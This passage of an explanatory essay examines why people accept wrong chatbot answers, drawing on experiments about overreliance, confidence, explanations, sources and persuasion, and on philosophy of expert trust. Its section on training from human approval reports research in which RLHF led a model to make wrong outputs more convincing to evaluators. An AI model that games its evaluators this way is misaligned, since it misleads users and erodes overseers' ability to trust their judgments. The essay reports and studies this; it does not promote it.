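The break-even point also assumes that people have to answer. If they do, the better option is whichever gives more right answers, however serious a mistake would be. If they can decline, they need a higher chance of being right when a mistake would do more harm. Copying the chatbot's answer may therefore be reasonable in a pub argument but not when selling a business.

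### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. On a single puzzle without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Hurried people who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

Study 3 tested whether incentives and feedback would help people reject wrong advice. Half of its 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the other half. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all advice. The d' values in the table are calculated from the follow rates.

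| Shaw and Nave's participants | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

The negative value for hurried participants suggests that they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. It is too small to mean that they preferred wrong advice, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit caused this difficulty.

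Payment and feedback raised d' to about the level of the students in the flight simulator, but this group still followed most of the wrong advice. They solved 64.2 percent of the puzzles they did without the assistant and only 45.5 percent of those where it had the wrong answer.

The group with payment and feedback did better on their own, so they needed a more accurate assistant to benefit from its help. The calculated break-even accuracy is about 53 percent for that group and about 31 percent for the group with neither. By the same logic, a chatbot has to be much more accurate to help a copyright lawyer with a copyright question than to help the shop owner.

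The same people in Study 3 received both the money and the feedback, so the study can't show which one made the difference. Money gives people a reason to think harder, while feedback shows them that the answer they just copied from the assistant was wrong, which they may be unable to discover by thinking.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined feedback more directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first two experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, so that over the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the condition.

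When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whom to trust. Over the whole series of four experiments, models with a record of being right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and models with a record of being wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback the figures were 38 and 48 percent, so a perfect record earned a model no extra trust. Jones and colleagues had expected people to pick up on contradictions or strained arguments even when nobody told them the answers. (With two options, a model that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, provided one knows which it is.)

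Feedback also failed to protect every student. In the first experiment, after students saw the always-wrong model fail four times in a row, it still persuaded 61 percent of them on a fifth question, which the researchers chose because the student felt unsure about it. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent would have switched to the model's answer by chance. These were deliberate attempts to persuade, and an ordinary mistake may persuade fewer people.

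In Study 3 and in Jones's experiments, participants needed someone else to tell them that the model had failed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to failures that anyone can see. They showed 577 U.S. adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

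Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The auction's rules made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth, so someone who expected the tool to succeed half the time should have bid 25 cents. The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool's record was a fair guide, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents between one error and five, while the record justified a fall of 20 cents.

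They had to write their own descriptions for the tool, and some may have doubted their skill or disliked gambling. That could explain the low bids, but it does less to explain why the bids varied so little.

Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers use the term "jagged frontier" to describe how AI systems fail at some things people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. If these results carry over to chatbots, a user who sees one miscount the letters in a word will not become especially wary of its answers about copyright. However, an exploratory analysis found that people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones, so newcomers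 may react differently.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

When lay users can't judge a question, declining to answer is often their best response. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people did this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made it the main outcome of the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, using six questions on such things as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*.

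Such details, like most people's birthdays, seldom appear in text. The model in the experiments, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong about them almost every time. Participants could leave any question blank or write "I don't know", but a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

In Study 1a, people could consult the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. Study 1b avoided this problem by showing people who asked for help one of three answers the model had given earlier. Participants without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those who could consult it. The later experiments added money and counted right answers.

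| Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, nothing at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, nothing at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
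| Study 4, nothing at stake, advice unrequested | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake, advice unrequested | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The model's wrong answers replaced people's correct answers as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In Study 3, when nothing was at stake, wrong answers rose from about 41 percent of responses without AI to 88 percent with it. About 30 points of that increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. The other 17 came from people who would otherwise have been right, and represent about three in five of the correct answers given without AI.

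Participants seem to have copied almost everything. With nothing at stake, people who had the model scored between 7 and 11 percent. Someone who copied all 18 recorded answers would have scored about 11 percent, because at least two of them (a green turtle and a white uniform) were acceptable under the study's scoring.

In the conditions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. Participants in Study 3, who saw a reminder of this before every question, asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They also gave more right answers and declined to answer a little more often, but the percentages in the table imply that they still lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without the model. The payment rule encouraged only moderate caution,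 since a wrong answer cost no more than a right one earned. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test a larger penalty.

Taken together with Jones's results, this suggests that feedback improved judgment more than money did in Shaw and Nave's Study 3. The comparison is loose, because a reason to try harder can help people solve a puzzle but can't help them remember something they never saw.

In Study 4, the chatbot's answer appeared beside each question without anyone asking for it, much as search engines now place an AI summary above their results. These answers reduced "I don't know" responses just as sharply, so a chatbot's answer can keep people from admitting they don't know something even when they haven't decided to rely on it.

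Whether it is sensible to take advice depends on what a person could know beforehand. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the effect "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool" because the advice was usually wrong, but nobody told the participants that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Newer models do much better on these questions. The study prints sample answers from GPT-5.5, which are right on five of the six questions by the study's own scoring. People used to a model like that would have good reason to use its answer instead of writing "I don't know".

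The experiments also had no condition in which the advice was mostly right, so they measure overreliance but not whether people can tell right advice from wrong. If the model were usually correct, people would presumably decline to answer even less often, and with good reason, but the experiments did not test this. They do show that being able to answer "I don't know" did not protect most people from a model whose reliability they could not judge.

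### Confidence and overrated performance

A person who accepts a wrong answer but remains unsure of it may still check it before acting. In these experiments, people mostly became more confident, as Shaw and Nave had expected, partly from earlier work by Spatharioti and colleagues. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, average confidence was 65 percent among people working alone and 77 percent among those with the assistant, although half of its answers were wrong. Accuracy was only about five points higher with the assistant, so confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 26 points, compared with 20 for people working alone. In Study 3, where people rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right.

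The film questions produced a far larger gap. In Study 2 of that series, with nothing at stake, people without AI judged their own knowledge fairly well. They rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28 percent of the time. With AI, average confidence was 76, and people were right 10 percent of the time.

People can be overconfident even when nobody has rigged the model. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. WBUR (2026) reported that they scored about three points higher than people without AI but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

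The participants had reason to judge themselves carefully, since the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a 2025 news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, most of them rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem, and often just pasted in the question and accepted the reply. Struggling with a problem gives people some warning that their answer may be wrong, and they get much less of it when they paste the problem into a chat window.

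People also overrate themselves without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the whole four-point overestimate. People who knew more about AI overestimated their scores more, so familiarity with the technology evidently does not help them judge which answers to doubt.

### From puzzles to points of law

The wrong answer about the logo, "You paid for it, so it's yours," is much like the wrong answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Many people would guess it themselves, and a reply that confirms their guess gives them no reason to check it. The shop owner would probably examine the reply more closely if the chatbot told her that her landlord owned the logo.

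But a puzzle contains everything needed to check its answer. Anyone who doubts that the bracket costs $10 can add up the prices, which is why trying harder helps. Some of the participants who rejected wrong advice had presumably solved the puzzle themselves. The shop owner can't work out which legal conditions the reply left out just by reading it and thinking about it, so if that is all she does, she will probably reject wrong answers even less often than they did.

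The film questions are closer to legal questions, because people either know the color of the uniform or have to look it up. The results also show that a small incentive achieves little when people can't reason their way to the answer. In Study 3, the incentive raised "I don't know" responses from 2 to 8 percent among people who could consult the model.

The shop owner can look up the law, but the experiments show little about how often people check a chatbot's answer elsewhere. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone searched elsewhere. Nobody in the film experiments could lose more than 60 cents. Someone selling a business has a much better reason to call a lawyer, so the rates in these experiments may overstate how often people act on a wrong answer to an important question.

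The error rates in the experiments may bias the results in the opposite direction, toward people accepting fewer wrong answers. A model that is wrong at least half the time gives people far more chances to become suspicious than a chatbot that is nearly always right. The shop owner also doesn't get the prompt feedback that Shaw and Nave gave their paid participants.

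## What makes a wrong answer convincing

The shop owner has to judge the reply about her logo by its visible features, such as its fluency, its confident tone and the reason it gives. Any of these would help her if right answers had it more often than wrong ones did. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, puts this in terms of odds:

odds(right | feature) = odds(right) × P(feature | right) / P(feature | wrong)

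Suppose a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. A reader who notices some feature of the answer should multiply those odds by the ratio of how often the feature appears in right answers to how often it appears in wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to sound sure, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the reader learns nothing from a confident tone. If the words "I'm not sure" appear in 10 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, an answer containing them has only even odds of being right, and the reader should check it. A feature misleads people when it changes their belief by more than this ratio warrants.

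### Confidence and length

A chatbot's answer doesn't normally show the model's internal confidence, such as the probability it assigns to the option it picks in a multiple-choice question (UC Irvine, 2025). Readers have to infer that confidence from the text.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how badly people judge whether a model's answer is correct. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on subjects from school to professional level. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, and they answered between 50 and 63 percent of the selected questions correctly.

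Readers thought the answers were more reliable than they were. When GPT-3.5's answers were grouped by how sure readers were of them, each group's average confidence differed from its share of right answers by an average of about 29 percentage points.

Readers also had trouble telling which answers were wrong. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they assigned the higher probability to the right one about 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, these figures correspond to a d' of 0.3 to 0.4 for readers and about 1 for the models. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors, but most of that information never reached readers. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject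 highly were not reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82 percent of the time they gave the same one. When they chose a different answer, the model had been right 39 percent of the time, compared with about half the time across all the questions, so people did tend to disagree when it was more likely to be wrong. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33 percent of the time.

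In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to begin by stating that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to write a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence followed the stated confidence closely. (When the researchers picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers told right answers from wrong ones better, which makes such wording a possible remedy.)

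Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident in answers with no explanation. But the extra text didn't help them pick out the right answers. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

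The instructions determined the tone and length of each answer, so neither depended on whether the answer was right. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is their velocity. In the short version with the instruction to sound sure, the justification was that collisions conserve velocity, which is false (they conserve momentum). The version with the instruction to sound unsure included an irrelevant reason to doubt the same correct answer. A reader who knew no physics would have been more confident after reading the first version, and would have learned something false from it.

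### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations, which give readers more to examine, help them judge a chatbot's answers. The 308 participants answered eight two-option factual questions and saw answers, half of them wrong, from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers took the facts from children's books of surprising facts and kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Participants could follow Theta's links but agreed not to search for themselves, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right.

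Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, and how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when Theta was wrong. The d' values are calculated from the agreement rates.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d' | Confidence when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
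| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | 4.9 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 | 5.6 |

When Theta gave a bare answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. This is because the researchers chose questions where the wrong answer was the one most people would have guessed. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the agreement rates themselves.

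Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. With half of the answers wrong, people who got explanations made slightly more correct choices than people who got bare answers. But Kim and colleagues report no reliable difference between the two increases, so the safer reading is that explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

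One reason may be that people couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. If no sources were given, they rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. (The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct, though they say it produced similar text when they simply asked the question.) Explanations also satisfied people's curiosity. After a wrong answer with no explanation, 65 percent wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 percent after a wrong answer with an explanation. An explanation can therefore stop a lay user from questioning an answer she might otherwise have doubted.

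Sources on their own, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. The links gave people a way to discover errors, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open them and 20 percent for those who had no links. Those who opened a link may also have been more careful to begin with.

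The result depends on the quality of the linked pages. Kim and colleagues took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that the pages were real, relevant and generally accurate, even when the answer was wrong. A chatbot can also produce links to pages that don't exist or don't support its answer. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so bad links may be just as convincing to a reader who never opens them.

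Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Readers could catch this with simple arithmetic, without knowing any geography. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3 percent when it didn't. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers didn't plant them, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

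A smaller study by the same group found a similar pattern in conversations with ChatGPT, which are more realistic than fixed answers from a fictional model. The 16 participants questioned ChatGPT freely while thinking aloud, and ended up agreeing with 33 of its 34 correct first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones.

### Conversational tone

A chatbot can also make a false answer more believable just by being chatty. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University news report, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, received a false answer in either a more conversational or a less conversational style, and then rated the chatbot's credibility.

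The conversational version got higher credibility ratings, even for claims as extreme as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a chatty style weakens people's usual prejudice that machines lack human intuition and judgment. Sundar adds that a reply seems tailored when it addresses exactly what the person asked.

In the same experiment, some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could press a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, some had to press such a button before going on, and the rest had neither an icon nor a button. The icon alone made no difference, much as the word "Verify" on the screen had made none in the flight simulator. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to press it did.

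People who chose to press the button may already have been suspicious, so the button probably accounts for only part of their lower trust. Because every answer was false, lower trust was always the right response, and the experiment can't show whether the same people would have kept their trust in a true answer after checking it. It does measure belief in a falsehood, or something near it, since a person who finds the source of a false medical claim credible is close to believing the claim.

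### Deliberate persuasion

In the experiments described so far, researchers did not tell the model to persuade the reader. Experiments that do so show how much a model's text can change people's minds, which is probably more than an ordinary mistake would. But not every change of mind is an error. Someone who changes her opinion about a tax may not be wrong, unlike someone who comes to believe a false headline.

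In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured belief in falsehoods directly by showing 1,192 people in the United States 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

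A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. It was apparently easier to make people doubt a true headline than believe a false one. Scoring well on a short test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation.

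Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This doesn't show that lies are inherently more persuasive, because part of the difference may come from people's initial ratings. Someone who already doubts a false headline can lower their rating only a little but can raise it a lot.

Honest and deceptive explanations are surprisingly easy to mix up. All five researchers checked the explanations separately, following fact-checking procedures. Yet in their printed trivia example, an aircraft's black box is painted matte black in the explanation labeled honest and bright orange in the one labeled deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. Unless someone swapped the labels when drawing the figure, all five missed a false but plausible sentence about corrosion-proof paint. This error does not affect the results above, which come from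 the headlines.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) also used questions with right and wrong answers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a ten-question quiz for money, with two options per question. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for success. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

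People working alone got 70.2 percent of answers right. They got 82.4 percent right when Claude argued for the right answer (a gain of 12.2 points) and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one (a loss of 15.1 points). Human persuaders had smaller effects, with accuracy of 78.0 and 62.4 percent. On these figures, talking to a persuader like Claude improves a person's accuracy on average only if it argues for the right answer more than about 55 percent of the time (15.1 / (12.2 + 15.1)).

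When Claude argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it 46 percent of the time, far less than the 80 percent who followed wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Many participants knew the answers, and the researchers had warned everyone that their partner's input might not be helpful. Participants also grew more discerning. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers did not reliably change. They improved without being told the correct answers, whereas the students in Jones's experiments did not learn to discount a bad model without feedback.

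A likely reason is that quiz takers sometimes noticed the model arguing for a wrong answer. After they had stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent before. This comparison overstates the effect, because people who know more both catch more errors and follow less advice. People need to know at least one of the answers to catch an error this way, so the shop owner, who asks only about copyright, might never catch one.

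Claude was more persuasive than people with money at stake. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with their 14, and used more words like "completely" and "totally". Liu and colleagues found that this emphatic vocabulary accounted for part of Claude's advantage. But DeepSeek v3, the model in their follow-up study, used such words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall.

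Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, suggest that AI is persuasive because of how much information it gives. They had AI models and human persuaders argue for British policies in text chats, and measured participants' agreement with the policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after each chat. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, so emphasis can't be essential to persuasion.

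The AI immediately wrote replies of almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted success very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did.

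This experiment measured attitudes, and whether Britain should adopt a policy has no objectively correct answer. A person who moved 13 points may have learned something true. In a further study, the AI increased donations to a children's charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with people who had a neutral chat. Donating more is a change in behavior, but it isn't a mistake either. The change in attitudes faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

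Hackenburg and colleagues ran every claim through an automated fact-checker and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the results and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. So people didn't notice which partners were telling them falsehoods, at least in a conversation of about 14 minutes on an issue they had not researched. A chatbot that surrounds its wrong answer about the logo with a dozen more statements about copyright would probably seem better informed to the shop owner, even if half of those statements were wrong too.

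### Training on human approval

Nobody asked for a persuasive argument in the logo example, but developers' practice of tuning models on people's judgments may produce one anyway. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simplified version where people just approve or reject each answer, the model's score is

approval = P(right) × P(approve | right) + P(wrong) × P(approve | wrong)

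Suppose a model is right half of the time, and evaluators approve 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65 percent. If it becomes right 70 percent of the time, approval rises to 75 percent. But approval also rises to 75 percent if the model is still right only half of the time and its wrong answers become convincing enough that evaluators approve 60 percent of them. The training procedure rewards both changes equally, because it uses only the evaluators' verdicts.

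Evaluators can spot errors in answers to easy questions, so a model can raise its score only by being right. On hard questions, evaluators are in much the same position as lay users, so whatever convinces a lay user also raises the model's score, even if the answer is wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. People judged whether the model's outputs were correct, before and after it was trained this way, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the true answers. After training, the rate at which people accepted incorrect outputs rose by 24 percent on a set of reading questions and by 18 percent on programming tasks. The researchers say they did not intend to produce this effect. Earlier demonstrations had relied on reward schemes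 designed to be easy to exploit, while this study used ordinary training methods.

The experiment is evidence that the mechanism can work. But it is two years old, and developers have since changed their models and training, so it is weak evidence about how much the mechanism contributes to any chatbot people use today. Checking answers against known solutions removes the incentive in tasks where this is possible, such as mathematics and programming, but it is much harder to do for advice about a freelancer's logo.

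Training may not be the only cause of overconfident text. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from people's preference for long, detailed explanations, and partly from the way a model writes its answer first and then continues with text that fits that answer. An explanation produced this way will support the answer whether the model's internal confidence was 95 percent or 40 percent, even if evaluators never rewarded the model for sounding sure.

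### Reasons too bad to accept

Still, people don't accept everything that a chatbot puts well. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied how people change their minds about everyday moral dilemmas after advice from a language model. In one of their three studies, the model gave good reasons, patently absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, and absurd reasons seem to have made the advice less persuasive than giving none.

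People in these studies seem to have judged only whether each piece of advice looked good enough. In one study, they rated human advisers as more trustworthy than models but were equally persuaded by both. In another, neither a model's past performance nor its perceived trustworthiness affected how much it persuaded people. Judging advice this way offers some protection, because people read the reasons and can reject them. But the standard is low, since advice without reasons also met it.

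Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so Landes and colleagues measured changes in judgment rather than belief in falsehoods. The use of dilemmas may also explain why good reasons added nothing in their study, while explanations added something in Danry's experiment with headlines. People already know most of what matters in an everyday dilemma, whereas an explanation of a headline can supply a supposed fact that they have never heard and can't dispute.

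Some of the deceptive explanations in Danry's experiment were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not have followed even if the explanation had been true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less with these explanations than with valid ones. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, recommends teaching people to recognize invalid arguments. This goes further than the experiment's evidence, because the experiment did not train anyone and the invalid explanations had no reliable effect on belief in true headlines.

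Readers can spot absurd reasons, invalid arguments and contradictions without knowing the subject, but this gives them only partial protection. Most of Kim's participants accepted the answer about Brazil and others like it, and a friendly tone made the absurd claim about ginger and cancer more credible.

The reply about the logo has none of these faults. It does not contradict itself, and the idea that whoever pays for a logo owns it is not absurd. The reasoning is also valid, because if all paid work were work made for hire, the shop owner would own the copyright. That premise is false, but a course in logic would teach her only that the conclusion depends on it.

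## How a person can check an answer without knowing the subject

The shop owner needs something outside the reply about her logo to test its premise against. People had this problem long before chatbots, for example when a patient's two doctors disagreed, and philosophers have asked what the patient can reasonably do.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe while remaining a novice. Such a person has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to use. Much of what he hears is "esoteric", meaning that he can't tell whether it is true, though some of it is "exoteric", or within his reach. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he might use:

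- the arguments that the experts give
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots pose a new challenge for people who rely on the strategies they use with familiar sources. Goldman's list helps explain why, because most of its items are less informative about a chatbot than about a person.

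Arguments can help a novice in two ways. He may be able to judge the premises and see that the conclusion follows, which the shop owner can't do. Or he may judge how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes and the rival never rebuts hers, she probably knows more. Goldman thinks quick, smooth answers might also indicate knowledge, but he warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give such answers without knowing the subject. This second kind of evidence is nearly useless with a chatbot, because it answers quickly and smoothly on any subject, whether or not it has the facts right, and there is usually no rival present to rebut it.

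A credential shows that qualified people examined someone and found that they had mastered the methods and basic facts of a field. A chatbot's nearest equivalent is a test score. The score gives the shop owner a rough idea of how often the model is right, which helps her decide whether to check its answers at all. But it's the same for every answer, so it can't show her which ones to doubt.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. A chatbot gains nothing if the shop owner keeps the logo. But the lack of a motive is reassuring only when the danger is a lie, and the answer about the logo is an honest mistake, or whatever the equivalent is for a machine. (Sycophancy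 is a partial exception. It gives her a reason to be more suspicious of an answer she was hoping for.)

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, although it isn't obvious how a novice could grade an expert's past answers. His solution is that a statement only experts can check may later become one that anyone can check. In 2001 only an astronomer could tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. A novice can infer that someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right knows something about the subject.

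This works when the user will soon find out whether the chatbot's answer was right, as with a spreadsheet formula. Mistakes in advice about ownership may not show up until there is a dispute. The shop owner could instead quiz the chatbot on copyright questions that the Copyright Office has answered in print, but a short quiz is weak evidence. A model that is wrong 20 percent of the time still has a one-in-three chance of getting five questions in a row right (0.8⁵ = 0.33). If it were wrong 10 percent of the time, the quiz would need 29 questions to bring the chance of a perfect score below 5 percent. Grading that many answers would take so much reading about copyright that the shop owner could probably then work out who owns the logo without the chatbot.

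The remaining item, agreement, is easy to check with chatbots because a person can always ask a second one. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that the list can help the people who most need it. He accepts that all five kinds of evidence are relevant, but argues that using them well takes the expertise that novices lack. In public disputes about climate change, both sides have fluent speakers and can name experts who agree with them. Those who reject the consensus call it groupthink, and a novice can't judge that charge without knowing how much climate scientists ought to rely on each other's work. In practice, Levy says, people use the five kinds of evidence to extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which works only if they trusted the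 right sources to begin with.

This is a serious problem when someone has to choose between rival groups. It is less serious for the logo question, because the law has an official text and an official body that explains it. But the shop owner still has to trust that body more than, say, an online forum of business owners who all believe that paying for a logo means owning it.

### Vigilance and prior beliefs

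A more hopeful view is that people are naturally careful about what others tell them. Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues (2010) claim in *Epistemic vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms that protect them from accidental and deliberate misinformation. Some chatbot experiments fit this view, since absurd reasons made advice less persuasive and people were less likely to accept explanations that contradicted themselves.

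But the shop owner may be vigilant about the wrong thing. Sperber and his co-authors think the main danger in what people tell each other comes from the speakers' interests and honesty, not their competence. Someone who asks whether a chatbot has a reason to deceive her will find none, and asking won't help her notice that the chatbot has left out two legal conditions.

Vigilance about the content of a claim also requires existing beliefs to compare it with. Mermelstein, Barlev and German (2021) set out to test one proposed function of these mechanisms, remembering who said something that conflicts with one's beliefs. The shop owner has no beliefs about the definition of a work made for hire, but she does believe that people generally own what they pay for. The wrong answer agrees with that belief, so if anything, she would be suspicious of the correct one.

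She therefore has to compare the answer with something else, such as the law itself, a second chatbot's answer or an argument for the other side.

### Looking up a source

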